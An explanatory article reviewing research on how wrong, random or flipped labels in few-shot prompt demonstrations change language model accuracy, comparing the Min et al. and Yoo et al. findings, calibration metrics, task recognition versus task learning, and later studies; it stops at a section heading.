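# How incorrect few-shot examples lower language model accuracy

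## Few-shot prompts and the ways their labels can be wrong

A few-shot prompt gives a language model a few worked examples of a task, called demonstrations, followed by a new case to complete. Each demonstration pairs an input with an answer, which in a classification task is a label such as "positive". People write these labels by hand, take them from datasets or use software to retrieve them from stored cases, so some are wrong. A model that follows the pattern in its prompt can repeat these mistakes, and may then get questions wrong that it answers correctly without demonstrations.

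Here is a prompt for sorting film reviews, with four demonstrations and a query:

```
Review: The jokes fall flat and the plot drags.   Sentiment: negative
Review: A warm, funny film with a superb cast.    Sentiment: positive
Review: I wanted my money back.                   Sentiment: negative
Review: The best thing I have seen this year.     Sentiment: positive
Review: A dull script and wooden acting.          Sentiment:
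```

The right continuation is "negative". Researchers have changed the four labels in several ways while keeping all five reviews the same, and these changes make quite different experiments.

| Labels | Review 1 | Review 2 | Review 3 | Review 4 | Answer to the query that fits the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | negative | positive | negative | positive | negative |
| Random (one draw) | negative | negative | negative | positive | no fixed rule |
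| Flipped | positive | negative | positive | negative | positive |
| Half-correct | negative | positive | positive | negative | no fixed rule |
| Homogeneous | positive | positive | positive | positive | positive |
| Meaningless | foo | bar | foo | bar | foo |

Some randomly assigned labels are correct by chance. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) drew each label uniformly from the task's own label set, so in a task with C classes each label had a one-in-C chance of being correct. With the paper's default of 16 demonstrations, that makes an average of eight correct labels in a two-class task, but only about one in a task with 14 topics. Individual prompts vary a lot. With four demonstrations and two classes, one draw in 16 makes every label correct and one in 16 makes every label wrong, as in the flipped row of the table. The one-in-C figure also depends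 on drawing labels uniformly. If 80% of the reviews are positive and labels are drawn in that same proportion, 68% of them will be correct on average (0.8² + 0.2²).

Flipped labels follow a rule, which is a swap when there are two classes and has to be a permutation when there are three or more. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) uses a cycle for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another: "entailment" becomes "neutral", "neutral" becomes "contradiction", and "contradiction" becomes "entailment". *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) uses a new cyclic permutation for every prompt, but within one prompt all inputs of a class have the same wrong label. Flipped labels therefore still separate the classes perfectly, whereas uniform random labels give no information about which input belongs to which class,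 even though half of them may be right.

Halawi and colleagues also tested half-correct prompts, in which half of the demonstrations have correct labels and half have permuted ones. If labels were instead drawn at random, on average half would be correct with two classes and a tenth with ten classes.

A count of errors is a poor description of a prompt. The homogeneous and half-correct rows each have two correct labels out of four, but in the homogeneous row every demonstration ends in the same word. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) put one label on all eight demonstrations and tested on items whose true label was the opposite.

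Meaningless labels that preserve the input-label mapping (the rule that links inputs to labels) are easy to confuse with ones that remove it. In the table, "foo" always stands for negative and "bar" for positive, which preserves the mapping and changes only the words. Liu removed the mapping by either repeating "foo" on every demonstration or shuffling five nonsense words among them. Min and colleagues also removed it, by pairing inputs at random with unrelated English words.

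Errors in practice are seldom as tidy as these. In *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, Bodner (2026) studied commercial classifiers that take a text and a fixed set of possible answers and estimate the probability of each answer. Bodner mislabelled part of a store of examples, drawing the wrong labels either uniformly or from the three classes most similar to the true one. For example, a bank customer's message about a failed top-up might carry the label for a pending top-up. Bodner also pointed out that a wrong label both removes correct evidence and adds evidence for a rival label. To separate these effects, Bodner compared deleting a demonstration with relabelling it, and compared spreading the wrong labels over several rivals with assigning them all to one.

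### From the next word to a classifier

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for every token that could come next. It writes text by choosing a token, adding it to the sequence and repeating. The film prompt ends with "Sentiment:", so the next token is the answer.

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) called this way of adapting to a task "in-context learning". They introduced GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, or weights, none of which changed during the tests. The model uses the demonstrations only as text to condition on, and their effect ends with the prompt. Brown and colleagues compared few-shot prompts, typically with 10 to 100 demonstrations, with one-shot prompts and with zero-shot prompts, which contain an instruction but no demonstrations. They deliberately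 left open whether a model learns a new task from the demonstrations or recognises one from its training. Researchers later found wrong labels useful for investigating this question.

A prompt with wrong labels can score lower than the same prompt with correct labels but higher than a prompt with no demonstrations, so "wrong labels hurt" is ambiguous without a zero-shot score. Zero-shot is a somewhat unfair baseline, as Brown and colleagues acknowledged, because an instruction alone may not make the expected form of the answer clear. A low zero-shot score can mean that the model cannot tell good reviews from bad, or only that the prompt did not show that a one-word answer was expected.

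To turn next-token probabilities into a classifier, researchers usually compare only the probabilities of the label words. The prediction is the label y with the highest P(y | prompt), where the prompt includes the demonstrations and the query. Suppose "negative" gets 6% of the probability, "positive" gets 4%, and other tokens get the remaining 90%. The classifier predicts "negative", with probabilities of 60% and 40% after rescaling the two to sum to one. The model's output can be very different when it generates text freely. In a zero-shot test with four animal names as labels, Liu found that three small models gave the correct label at most 0.2% of the probability on average, yet ranked it above the other three labels about 80% of the time or more.

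Other ways of reading the answer can change the score. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* has the model generate its most probable continuation and excludes items where that is not a recognisable label. Min and colleagues used both the direct comparison and a "channel" version, which compares how probable the input is given each label. When answers run to several tokens, Brown and colleagues mostly compared the probability per token, so that longer answers would not be penalised for their length.

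### Chance, and scores below it

On a test set with equal numbers of examples in each of C classes, random guessing gives an accuracy of 1/C. Suppose a model scores 90% on a two-class task with correctly labeled demonstrations, and the labels are then flipped. If the model ignores the flipped labels, it stays near 90%. If it adopts them completely, its right and wrong answers swap, and it scores 10%. Random guessing gives 50%, as does choosing the same label every time.

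A score clearly below 50% means the model must be following the flipped rule on many of the items, since it has to tell the two classes apart to get them backwards. A score of 50% is harder to interpret. It may reflect confusion, a fixed preference for one word, or a mixture of following the flip and ignoring it. Suppose a model follows the flip on a fraction f of the items, chosen without regard to difficulty, and otherwise answers as before. If its accuracy with correct labels is a, it scores (1 − f)a + f(1 − a), which equals 50% at f = ½ for any value of a.

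With more than two classes, Halawi and colleagues could check more directly whether the model copies the false rule. They counted how often it chose the specific wrong label that the permutation assigns, and divided by the rate expected from guessing. A model that picks labels at random scores about 1, and one that copies the false rule scores higher.

Accuracy below chance is evidence that a model learned a flipped rule only if the test set is balanced. When all the demonstrations have the same label, Liu reports accuracy only on items from the other class, because items from the demonstrated class are trivially easy to get right. A model that always repeats the demonstrated label gets 0% on such a test without having learned any flipped rule. Some papers also flip the labels used for scoring. In *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023), a model that follows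 the flipped demonstrations perfectly can score 100%, so high accuracy there corresponds to low accuracy in papers that score against the original labels. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) also scores against flipped labels in one experiment.

Flipping labels reveals little if the model couldn't do the task with correct labels. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) notes that the largest original GPT-3 model did no better than guessing on two of the paper's datasets, so accuracy that stays flat as labels are flipped doesn't show robustness on those datasets. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) prints such cases in grey for the same reason.

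### Calibrated accuracy

A model with a fixed preference for one label can have low accuracy even when it separates the classes well. For example, it might give two negative reviews "positive" probabilities of 0.66 and 0.72, and two positive reviews 0.84 and 0.91. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, it labels all four positive and gets 50% accuracy, but any cut-off between 0.72 and 0.84 would classify them all correctly. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) showed a real case of this with GPT-3, where moving the cut-off to 0.68 for one sentiment prompt gave 94% accuracy.

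For two classes, Halawi and colleagues define calibrated accuracy by counting an item as correct if the true label's probability is higher than that label's median probability over the dataset. In the example, the median for "positive" is 0.78, so all four reviews count as correct. For C classes, the threshold is the (C − 1)/C quantile instead of the median, and guessing still scores 1/C. With four classes, the true label's probability has to be in the top quarter of that label's probabilities across the dataset.

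This calibration removes a constant bias toward one label, whether the bias comes from the prompt's wording, the mix of demonstrations or how common a word is in the training text. It does not correct a reversed ranking. If flipped demonstrations lead the model to give negative reviews higher "positive" scores than positive reviews, calibrated accuracy still falls below chance. The method also relies on balanced classes. If 80% of the reviews were positive, a cut at the median would still label half of them negative, so at least 30% of the answers would be wrong.

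Zhao and colleagues estimated the tilt without using a dataset, by putting a content-free input such as "N/A" in the place of the query. In one prompt the model rated "N/A" 61.8% positive. Dividing each label's probability by its value for "N/A" then amounts to moving the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.618. (This is a different matter from calibration in the statistical sense, which asks whether a model that is 70% confident is right 70% of the time.)

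I don't think either corrected figure measures the accuracy a user sees. In the four-review example, calibrated accuracy is 100% even though the model would call every film good.

### Layers, the residual stream and attention heads

Some of the later evidence comes from inside the model, so a little anatomy is necessary. Nearly all of the models in these experiments are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. GPT-3 has 96 of them. The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers (12,288 in GPT-3), and every layer then adds something to that vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the process as a running sum:

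stream after a layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

This running vector is the residual stream, and each token position has its own. Layers only add to the stream, so at any depth it equals the initial vector plus everything the layers have added so far. Barez and colleagues credit *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) with this picture, in which the parts of a model read from a shared stream and write back to it.

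The MLP, short for multi-layer perceptron, works on each position separately. Attention moves information between positions through several attention heads in each layer. A head computes a "query" vector from the current position and a "key" vector from each position it can read. The better a key matches the query, the more weight that position receives, and the weights add up to one. The head then uses these weights to combine "value" vectors from those positions, transforms the result, and adds it to the current stream. In the film prompt, a head at the final colon could put most of its weight on the word "positive" after the second review and carry information derived from that word to the place where the answer will appear.

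*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes how, at each position in the text, an attention head reads only from that position and earlier ones. The model can therefore use all four demonstrations when it processes the query, but it cannot use the query when it processes the first review.

After the last layer, an output step converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the probabilities. Because the model's structure is additive, researchers can experiment on its internals. They can apply the output step to a vector from a middle layer (the logit lens), or remove a single head's contribution and run the rest of the model. Pythia-1B, a small open model often used for this work, has 128 heads, and GPT-3 has 9,216.

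### What it means for a model to "know better"

Halawi and colleagues started from the conjecture that a model given wrong demonstrations "knows" the right answer but outputs a wrong one. "Knows" can mean that the model answers the same question correctly without demonstrations. It can also mean that the correct answer is readable from the model's internal vectors during the same run that ends in a wrong answer.

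What counts as knowing in the internal sense depends on how researchers read the model's internal states. A probe is a small classifier trained on the model's internal vectors. Halawi and colleagues consider success with a probe a low bar, particularly on easy tasks, because vectors with so many numbers may contain the answer in a form the model never uses. The logit lens is a stricter test, since the answer has to lie along a direction that the model's output step uses. *Inside-Out* (2025) defines a model as having hidden knowledge when a scoring method with access to its internal states recovers clearly more facts than any method limited to its output probabilities.

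The behavioural and internal tests can disagree because the first runs the model without demonstrations and the second runs it with wrong ones. A model might classify a review correctly with no demonstrations, while wrong demonstrations change its processing so early that no later layer holds a readable correct answer. A model may also fail zero-shot because the instruction left the answer format unclear, then hold the right answer in its middle layers once the demonstrations show the format, even though their labels are wrong. Even a model that scores 80% on both tests can miss different reviews on each.

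## Whether correct labels matter

In February 2022, Min and colleagues reported that replacing the labels in few-shot demonstrations with random ones barely changed models' scores. This is surprising because a few-shot prompt looks like a very small training set, and a model would learn almost nothing from random labels in ordinary supervised training.

They used six language models, from GPT-2 Large with 774 million parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion, and read each model's answers by two methods, "direct" and "channel", giving 12 set-ups. Of their 26 datasets, 16 were classification tasks such as sentiment analysis and hate speech detection, and ten were multiple-choice tasks such as science questions. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations. They tested GPT-3 and one other large model on only six of the datasets because resources were limited.

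Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points compared with correct labels. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. MetaICL, a version of GPT-2 Large trained further on many tasks formatted as few-shot prompts, had the smallest losses, at 0.1 to 0.9 points. In a follow-up on nine of the datasets, Min and colleagues made every label wrong. MetaICL kept 92% of the benefit of demonstrations in classification and all of it in multiple choice, and GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, kept 97% in multiple choice.

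The result held across different numbers of demonstrations and different prompt formats. With between 4 and about 32 demonstrations, the loss from random labels was usually 0.8 to 1.6 points, and prompts written by hand for each dataset gave similar results to the bare default format. Drawing the random labels in the proportions of the real data, instead of uniformly, reduced the loss further, from 5.0 to 3.5 points for GPT-J in classification.

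The paper reports exceptions. GPT-J lost nearly 10 points in classification when every label was wrong, although it still did significantly better than with no demonstrations. With random labels, it lost nearly 14 points on one dataset of financial news sentences, and a few hate speech datasets also showed clear losses.

### Direct and channel prediction

The two methods of reading an answer turn out to matter a good deal in this dispute. Write the demonstrations as inputs x₁ to x₁₆ with labels y₁ to y₁₆, and the query as x. The methods then choose the label y that gives the highest value of:

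```
direct:    P( y | x₁, y₁, ..., x₁₆, y₁₆, x )
channel:   P( x | y₁, x₁, ..., y₁₆, x₁₆, y )
```

The direct method, which is the usual one, compares the probabilities of the labels after the query. The channel method puts every label before its input. To classify "A dull script and wooden acting", the researcher puts "negative" before the review and calculates the probability the model assigns to the review's words, then does the same with "positive". The answer is the label that makes the words more probable.

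Bayes' theorem connects the direct and channel methods, since P(y | x) is proportional to P(x | y) × P(y). If all the labels are equally common, a model with perfectly consistent probabilities would rank them the same way by either method. Real models aren't that consistent, and the channel method is less sensitive to wrong labels. One likely reason is that in the channel method the model predicts a whole sentence, and that sentence's probability depends heavily on what the model learned about English in training. In the direct method, the model predicts only a label, and the prompt has just shown it 16 labels in the same position.

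### Four parts of a demonstration

If the correct pairing adds so little, the benefit must come from something else in the demonstrations. Min and colleagues distinguished four possible sources and disrupted each in turn, using MetaICL and GPT-J on the same nine datasets.

| Part | What the altered demonstrations contained | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Input-label mapping | Real inputs, random labels from the task's own set | 0 to 5 points below correct labels (all 12 set-ups) |
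| Distribution of the inputs | Random sentences from a news corpus, random labels | A further 3 to 16 points lower in three of four set-ups |
| Label set | Real inputs, each with a random English word | Direct: 5 to 16 points below random labels. Channel: 0 to 2 points below, sometimes slightly above |
| Format | Inputs with no labels, or labels with no inputs | About the same as no demonstrations, or worse |

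Inputs from the wrong source hurt performance most consistently. Direct GPT-J fell below its zero-shot score on the multiple-choice tasks. Min and colleagues suggest that familiar-looking inputs make the task more like the text prediction the model was trained on. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) also supports the importance of inputs, describing how demonstrations whose labels are all correct can do harm if their inputs are of a different kind from the query.

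The difference between the methods in the label-set row makes sense because a direct model must produce the label, so it helps to have seen the permitted labels, while a channel model is given the label and only has to score the input.

The format of demonstrations matters even when some or all of their content is meaningless. In classification, direct MetaICL kept 95% of the benefit of demonstrations when random news sentences were paired with random labels, but did significantly worse when the sentences were left out. Channel models kept 75% to 87% of the benefit with real inputs and meaningless English words as labels, and did worse without any labels. Alternating inputs and short answers seems useful in itself, because it shows the model what sort of text comes next.

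Min and colleagues concluded that these models do not learn new tasks at test time, if learning means picking up the input-label correspondence from the prompt. The models already have the correspondence from training, for instance between an admiring review and the word "positive", and the demonstrations help them apply it. Min and colleagues also allow a looser definition, under which adapting to the inputs, labels and format counts as learning. In a reply to reviewers, they added that random labels would probably fail on tasks that are rare in the training text, and that relying on few-shot prompts for those tasks could be risky.

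Every altered prompt in this design also breaks the mapping from inputs to labels, so the test with random English words can't show whether a correct mapping would have made up for the missing class names.

### The reply by Yoo and colleagues

In *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022) responded to the original paper at the same conference with a counterexample. On a hate speech dataset, GPT-J's accuracy with correct labels and with entirely wrong ones differed by as much as 80 points. (The averages in their full results are somewhat closer, at 80.5% with correct labels and 14.0% with wrong ones.) They argued that an average over many datasets can stay nearly flat while results on single tasks change enormously, and that the field needed to measure the effect of labels instead of judging by eye that the bars in a chart look similar.

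They proposed two measures. Label-correctness sensitivity is the slope of a straight line fitted to scores at different shares of correct labels:

```
accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × (percentage of correct labels)
```

The slope β₁ is the number of points of accuracy lost for each percentage point increase in incorrect labels. Across 17 classification datasets, Yoo and colleagues found an average slope of about 0.31 with the direct method, which means accuracy falls by about 31 points when all the labels are wrong instead of correct. Slopes for individual datasets ranged from slightly below zero, where wrong labels did no harm, to 0.815 for hate speech.

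Their other measure, the Ground-truth Label Effect Ratio or GLER, compares the loss from random labels with the whole benefit of the demonstrations:

```
         accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with random labels
GLER  =  ----------------------------------------------------------
         accuracy with correct labels − zero-shot accuracy
```

A value of 0 means random labels work as well as correct ones, and 1 means they work no better than having no demonstrations. Yoo and colleagues cut off values outside this range.

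The full results for GPT-J show how much the effect of incorrect labels varies from task to task. "Shuffled" here means that the prompt keeps its 16 correct labels but randomly assigns them to the wrong inputs.

| Dataset (GPT-J, direct, accuracy in %) | Zero-shot | Correct | Random | Shuffled | All wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 75.5 | 90.3 | 53.6 | 64.0 | 49.4 |
| Types of question (TREC) | 21.6 | 49.2 | 28.1 | 30.4 | 17.9 |
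| Financial news | 29.6 | 71.0 | 20.2 | 44.8 | 18.3 |
| Hate speech | 89.5 | 80.5 | 64.0 | 87.7 | 14.0 |
| Pronoun inference (WNLI) | 56.3 | 46.8 | 46.5 | 49.6 | 48.5 |

On the film reviews, GPT-J scored 22 points lower with randomly labeled demonstrations than with no demonstrations, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that labels hardly matter. When all the labels were wrong, its accuracy was close to 50%, so it didn't learn the reversed rule. Its macro-F1 score in that condition was 33.7, about what a classifier gets by giving every review the same label.

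GLER can be misleading when the formula gives a value below 0 or above 1, because the value is then cut off. For the question types, it is (49.2 − 28.1) / (49.2 − 21.6), or about 0.77. For the film reviews, the formula gives 2.5, which is reduced to 1, so a prompt that seriously lowers accuracy gets the same value as one that has no effect. For hate speech, correct demonstrations score below zero-shot, so the denominator is negative and the formula gives −1.8. This is raised to 0, the value for a task on which labels make no difference. The slope is a better guide in such cases.

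Yoo and colleagues also tested a condition missing from the earlier design. They replaced the class names with letters, numbers or random tokens but kept the mapping intact, so that, for example, every positive review had the same letter. On eight datasets this worked better than real class names assigned at random. A model can therefore use the pairing of inputs and labels even when the labels are unrelated to the task.

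### One set of scores, two conclusions

Suppose a model does a two-class task with these scores:

| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct labels | 70% |
| Random labels | 62% |
| All labels wrong | 54% |
| Zero-shot | 50% |

Demonstrations with correct labels raise accuracy by 20 points over zero-shot. With random labels the gain is still 12 points, and even when every label is wrong, accuracy is higher than with no demonstrations. This would be a typical case of Min and colleagues' finding.

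Yoo and colleagues could also cite these figures. With random labels, the model loses 8 of the 20 points it gained from correctly labeled examples, which is a GLER of 0.4, and the slope is (70 − 54) / 100 = 0.16. The model's error rate rises from 30% to 38%, so it makes about a quarter more mistakes.

The conclusion also depends on the zero-shot score, which the labels don't affect. If a clearer instruction raised that score from 50% to 64%, random labels would still lower accuracy by 8 points, but the random-label prompt would now do worse than a prompt with no demonstrations, and GLER would rise from 0.4 to its maximum of 1. The conclusion would change from "most of the benefit remains" to "demonstrations with random labels do harm", even though the model's response to labels hadn't changed.

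### Where the disagreement comes from

The two papers' data don't flatly contradict each other. Their experiments are similar but involve different choices, and nearly all of the choices in the second paper make the labels look more important.

The most obvious difference between the two studies is what counts as a bad prompt. Min and colleagues' main result concerns random labels, half of which are correct in a two-class task, while Yoo and colleagues' main result compares correct labels with entirely wrong ones. Given Yoo and colleagues' average slope of 0.31, entirely wrong labels would lower accuracy by 31 points, and random labels would lower it by only about 15 points with two classes or 25 with five. With two classes, this difference explains a factor of two, which is not nearly enough to account for the gap between 31 points and the 2.6 that Min and colleagues found.

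The choice between the direct and channel methods explains more of the difference between the two papers' results. Yoo and colleagues found that models were, on average, less sensitive to incorrect labels with the channel method than with the direct one. Min and colleagues used the channel method for classification in their follow-up tests, which varied the number of correct labels. Both papers report results for GPT-J on the financial news dataset, which can be compared on nearly equal terms. With the channel method, Min and colleagues found that random labels lowered F1 by nearly 14 points, their worst case. With the direct method, Yoo and colleagues' results show a loss of 36 points of F1, or 51 points of accuracy. The two groups prepared the data slightly differently, but hardly enough to explain such a large gap.

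The choice between F1 and accuracy matters most when one class is much more common than the others. Macro-F1, which Min and colleagues used for classification, calculates a score for each class from its false alarms and misses, then gives every class equal weight. On the hate speech data, replacing correct labels with random ones lowered GPT-J's accuracy by 16 points but its macro-F1 by only 4. Without demonstrations, GPT-J scored 89.5% accuracy and 47.2 macro-F1, almost exactly what a classifier gets by giving every post the most common label. Correct demonstrations raised macro-F1 by less than a point, so it had little room to fall when the labels were random.

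This also makes the 80-point case weaker evidence than it first appears. About nine in ten posts in that dataset have the same label, so a prompt with the same mix has that label on about 14 of its 16 demonstrations. Making every label wrong removes it from all 14. A model that favours frequent labels would then stop giving the answer that is right for about nine in ten posts, whether or not it used the pairing between posts and labels. The shuffled condition, which keeps the label counts but breaks the pairing, scored 87.7%, higher than correct labels did. Correct pairing therefore had no measurable benefit on this dataset, and the drop to 14.0% probably comes mostly from the change in label frequencies.

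Yoo and colleagues suspected this, so they repeated the test on their imbalanced datasets with equal numbers of demonstrations from each class. The average slope was still 0.189 for GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters, and 0.308 for GPT-J. Frequency explains part of the effect on those datasets. Shuffling alone also lowered GPT-J's score by 26 points on both financial news and film reviews, a drop much too large to dismiss as a side effect of frequency.

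The average loss in accuracy also includes tasks that a model can't do with any labels, which pull the average toward zero. On WNLI, a small dataset about what a pronoun refers to, GPT-J scored 46.8% with correct labels and 46.5% with random ones, both below its zero-shot score. Yoo and colleagues found that the datasets with slopes below 0.1 were mostly ones where the model did little better than guessing. Min and colleagues had noted in a footnote that several of their smaller models, when used with the direct method, were not significantly better than guessing on many classification datasets.

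Overall, the second paper is more convincing about how much labels can matter. A loss of 2.6 points fairly describes the first paper's average, but it would have badly misled anyone who used it to predict the loss on a particular task, with the ordinary direct method and a model that can do the task. The more surprising half of Min and colleagues' finding holds up, which is that demonstrations with bad labels can still help a great deal by showing what the inputs and answers look like.

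### Recognising a task and learning a new one

Part of the dispute is resolved if demonstrations help a model in two ways. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) called these task recognition and task learning in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*. In task recognition, the model uses the demonstrations to identify a familiar task, then answers from its training. In task learning, it uses them to learn a new mapping from inputs to labels.

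They gave task recognition an exact definition. A model that only recognises tasks gives the same prediction if it sees the inputs and the labels as two separate collections, without knowing which belongs to which:

```
P( y | x, the pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) )  =  P( y | x, all the xᵢ, all the yᵢ )
```

The shuffled prompts of Yoo and colleagues come close to a direct test of this equation, since they contain the same inputs and the same labels in different pairs. GPT-J's fall from 90.3% to 64.0% on film reviews is far from what pure recognition predicts. GPT-NeoX lost only 4 points on the same dataset, from 88.3% to 84.3%, so it could have been relying almost entirely on recognition there. (The test isn't perfect, because shuffling also changes the order of the labels, and order has effects of its own.)

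Pan and colleagues used three kinds of prompt to separate recognising a task from learning it through the pairing of inputs and labels. Prompts with correct labels allow a model to do both, while prompts with labels drawn at random from the real label set allow only recognition. The third kind had no task description and used abstract labels, such as numbers or letters, paired consistently with the classes. They reassigned these symbols for every prompt because they had noticed that even "0" is somewhat associated with "negative". A model can't do well with abstract labels by recognising their names, so it must use the pairing.

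They ran the three conditions on 16 classification datasets with models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families. With random labels, even very small models did clearly better than guessing. The smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, scored about 10 points above chance with eight demonstrations. But accuracy with random labels stayed roughly flat as they added demonstrations. Accuracy with abstract labels started lower and rose with more demonstrations, especially in larger models. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract labels as with correct real ones.

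This explains much of the earlier conflict. With few demonstrations and a small model, the model relies almost entirely on task recognition, so correct labels improve accuracy little more than random ones. Most set-ups in Min and colleagues' study used models with 13 billion parameters or fewer. As task learning gets stronger, accuracy rises with correct labels but not with random ones. The kind of task also matters. Pan and colleagues found that abstract labels helped much less in natural language inference than in sentiment analysis, which suggests that the models relied on what they already knew for harder tasks.

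Task recognition and task learning are not cleanly separated. A model that is good at task learning may also learn from random labels that the inputs don't predict the answer, which would make it less accurate than recognition alone would. Its random-label score would then understate its task recognition. Pan and colleagues also admit that learning an abstract mapping might itself be a sophisticated kind of recognition, in which the model notices that "1" stands for "positive" and applies a familiar task with new labels.

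Even so, others have found the distinction between task recognition and task learning useful. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, tracked the two abilities during training and found that they compete, and that few-shot performance tends to be worse when the competition is stronger. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) traces them to different attention heads. The recognition heads attend more to the labels in the demonstrations, while the learning heads attend more to the query.

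### Losses of confidence that accuracy misses

Accuracy only measures whether the model gives the correct label the highest probability. Suppose a model gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 with correct demonstrations and 0.60 with randomly labeled ones. In a two-class task, it is right both times, so its accuracy doesn't change, even though its confidence has fallen from near certainty to not far above chance.

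In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Jannik Kossen, Yarin Gal and Tom Rainforth repeated the random-label test using log likelihood, which detects this. Log likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label, averaged over the test items. In the example it falls from −0.05 to −0.51. The researchers drew random labels from the training data, so that common labels stayed common, and tested models from the LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon families on nine tasks. They measured performance with every number of demonstrations from zero up to the most that would fit in the prompt, rather than only with 16.

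When a model could do the task with correct labels, random labels almost always lowered its log likelihood significantly. For LLaMA-2 70B, the largest model tested, this happened on all nine tasks. The drop was 0.51 on film reviews and 0.80 on news topics. A drop of 0.51 means that the geometric mean of the probability assigned to the correct label fell to about 60% of its value with correct labels. The models also spread their probability more evenly over the labels as they saw more demonstrations with random labels, which is desirable when the labels are noise.

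Incorrect labels had a less visible effect on accuracy than on log likelihood. Among the Falcon models on film reviews, only the 40-billion-parameter version lost much accuracy, though log likelihood got worse for the others too. The LLaMA models lost accuracy more often, sometimes falling close to the level of random guessing.

Kossen and colleagues give four reasons why the original study could have missed the effect. It had no probabilistic measure. Its main experiments used a fixed number of 16 demonstrations, while the damage grows with longer prompts. Only one of its models had more than 20 billion parameters. Accuracy on some of its tasks may have been near chance to begin with. Using a probabilistic measure, Kossen and colleagues found that small models do respond to the labels, in their probabilities if not always in their answers. This conflicts with Pan and colleagues, who had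 called the gap between correct and random labels insignificant for small models.

They also used a task that no model could have seen in training to test the claim that models don't learn new mappings from a prompt. Two of the researchers took private messages they had sent each other and asked the models to say who wrote each one. A model might know how to identify authors in general, but it couldn't know these two people's habits. Every model except one small Falcon version did better than guessing, and LLaMA-2 improved as it saw more examples. This is strong evidence against the strict reading of Min and colleagues' conclusion, because the models had no stored mapping to retrieve for this task.

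Someone who uses only the model's top answer may not notice a loss of confidence, but a system that sends low-confidence cases to a person will send many more of them. A slightly harder query or a few more wrong labels can also turn a low-confidence correct answer into a wrong one.

### Results since 2025

*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* repeats the original test fairly closely on newer models. It uses Min and colleagues' 16 classification datasets with three small transformers (Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B) and four models of about the same size built wholly or partly from a different kind of layer, called a state-space layer. The prompts had 4 to 32 demonstrations, with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the labels correct.

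Accuracy varied strongly with the share of correct labels, which the paper describes as contradicting the 2022 result. Extra demonstrations lowered accuracy when no more than a quarter of the labels were correct, but helped most of the models when three quarters were. With random labels, accuracy changed with the number of demonstrations in much the same way as when half the labels were correct.

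The comparison with the 2022 results isn't exact. This study compared the models' scores for the first token of each possible answer, which is a form of the direct method, so it was likely to find more sensitivity to labels than the channel results showed. But it does show that strong label effects aren't confined to very large models, although Pan and colleagues' results might have suggested they were.

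Incorrect labels have much larger effects when the demonstrations are chosen to resemble the query, which is now a common way to build a prompt. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied models that label political texts using a codebook that defines each category. For every query, they retrieved the most similar texts from a training set and added them, with their labels, as demonstrations. They then swapped labels between categories, such as "assassination" and "terrorism", without changing the retrieved texts or their order.

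Llama-3.3-70B's F1 score on reports of political violence in Pakistan fell from 0.806 to 0.430 when the examples were labeled incorrectly, even though the prompt still contained the correct definition of every category. Without the definitions, the score was only slightly lower, at 0.402. The losses were much smaller on two other datasets, at 0.073 for news reports of protests and 0.027 for party manifestos, which have 49 categories. Written definitions therefore offer some protection against contradictory examples, but they offered very little on the violence reports.

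Mishra and colleagues also tested how much of the benefit of retrieval depends on a language model. They took the retrieved examples and picked the most common label among them. On the two datasets where retrieval helped most, this vote recovered 74% to 93% of the improvement that Mistral-7B, the smaller of their two main models, gained from the same examples. Most of the useful information was in the retrieved examples' labels. Randomly chosen demonstrations lowered the score in all 12 of their comparisons.

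That last result seems to contradict what Min and colleagues found, but the two studies used different prompts. The models in the 2022 study had been trained only to predict text, or on few-shot prompts, and the demonstrations were often the only indication of the task and the allowed answers. Mishra and colleagues used instruction-tuned models and gave them both pieces of information in the instructions. If the instructions already cover the label set and the format, a demonstration mainly adds information about which label goes with which kind of input, and a wrong label makes that information incorrect.

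Few of these experiments provide much evidence about the scattered mistakes found in real collections of examples. Bodner's study of commercial classifiers, which also used demonstrations similar to the query, comes closest. With 30% of the labels wrong, accuracy fell by 3.9 points when the errors were spread evenly over the classes, and by 7.0 points when each wrong label came from a class similar to the true one. These are losses of 0.13 and 0.23 points per percentage point of wrong labels, smaller than the average slope of 0.31 from 2022 but well above zero. When the wrong labels came from similar classes, accuracy was only 0.7 points higher with the examples than without them (uncertainty range −1.5 to +2.9), so there was no longer a clear reason to include them.

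Bodner's comparison of deleting and relabelling demonstrations shows that most of this harm comes from the wrong labels themselves rather than from missing information. Giving demonstrations wrong labels lowered accuracy by 13.1 points more than removing the same demonstrations from the prompt. If labels made no difference, relabelling should have done less harm than deletion, since relabelled examples still show the model relevant inputs, the permitted answers and the format.

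## How the frequency, order and choice of labels affect answers

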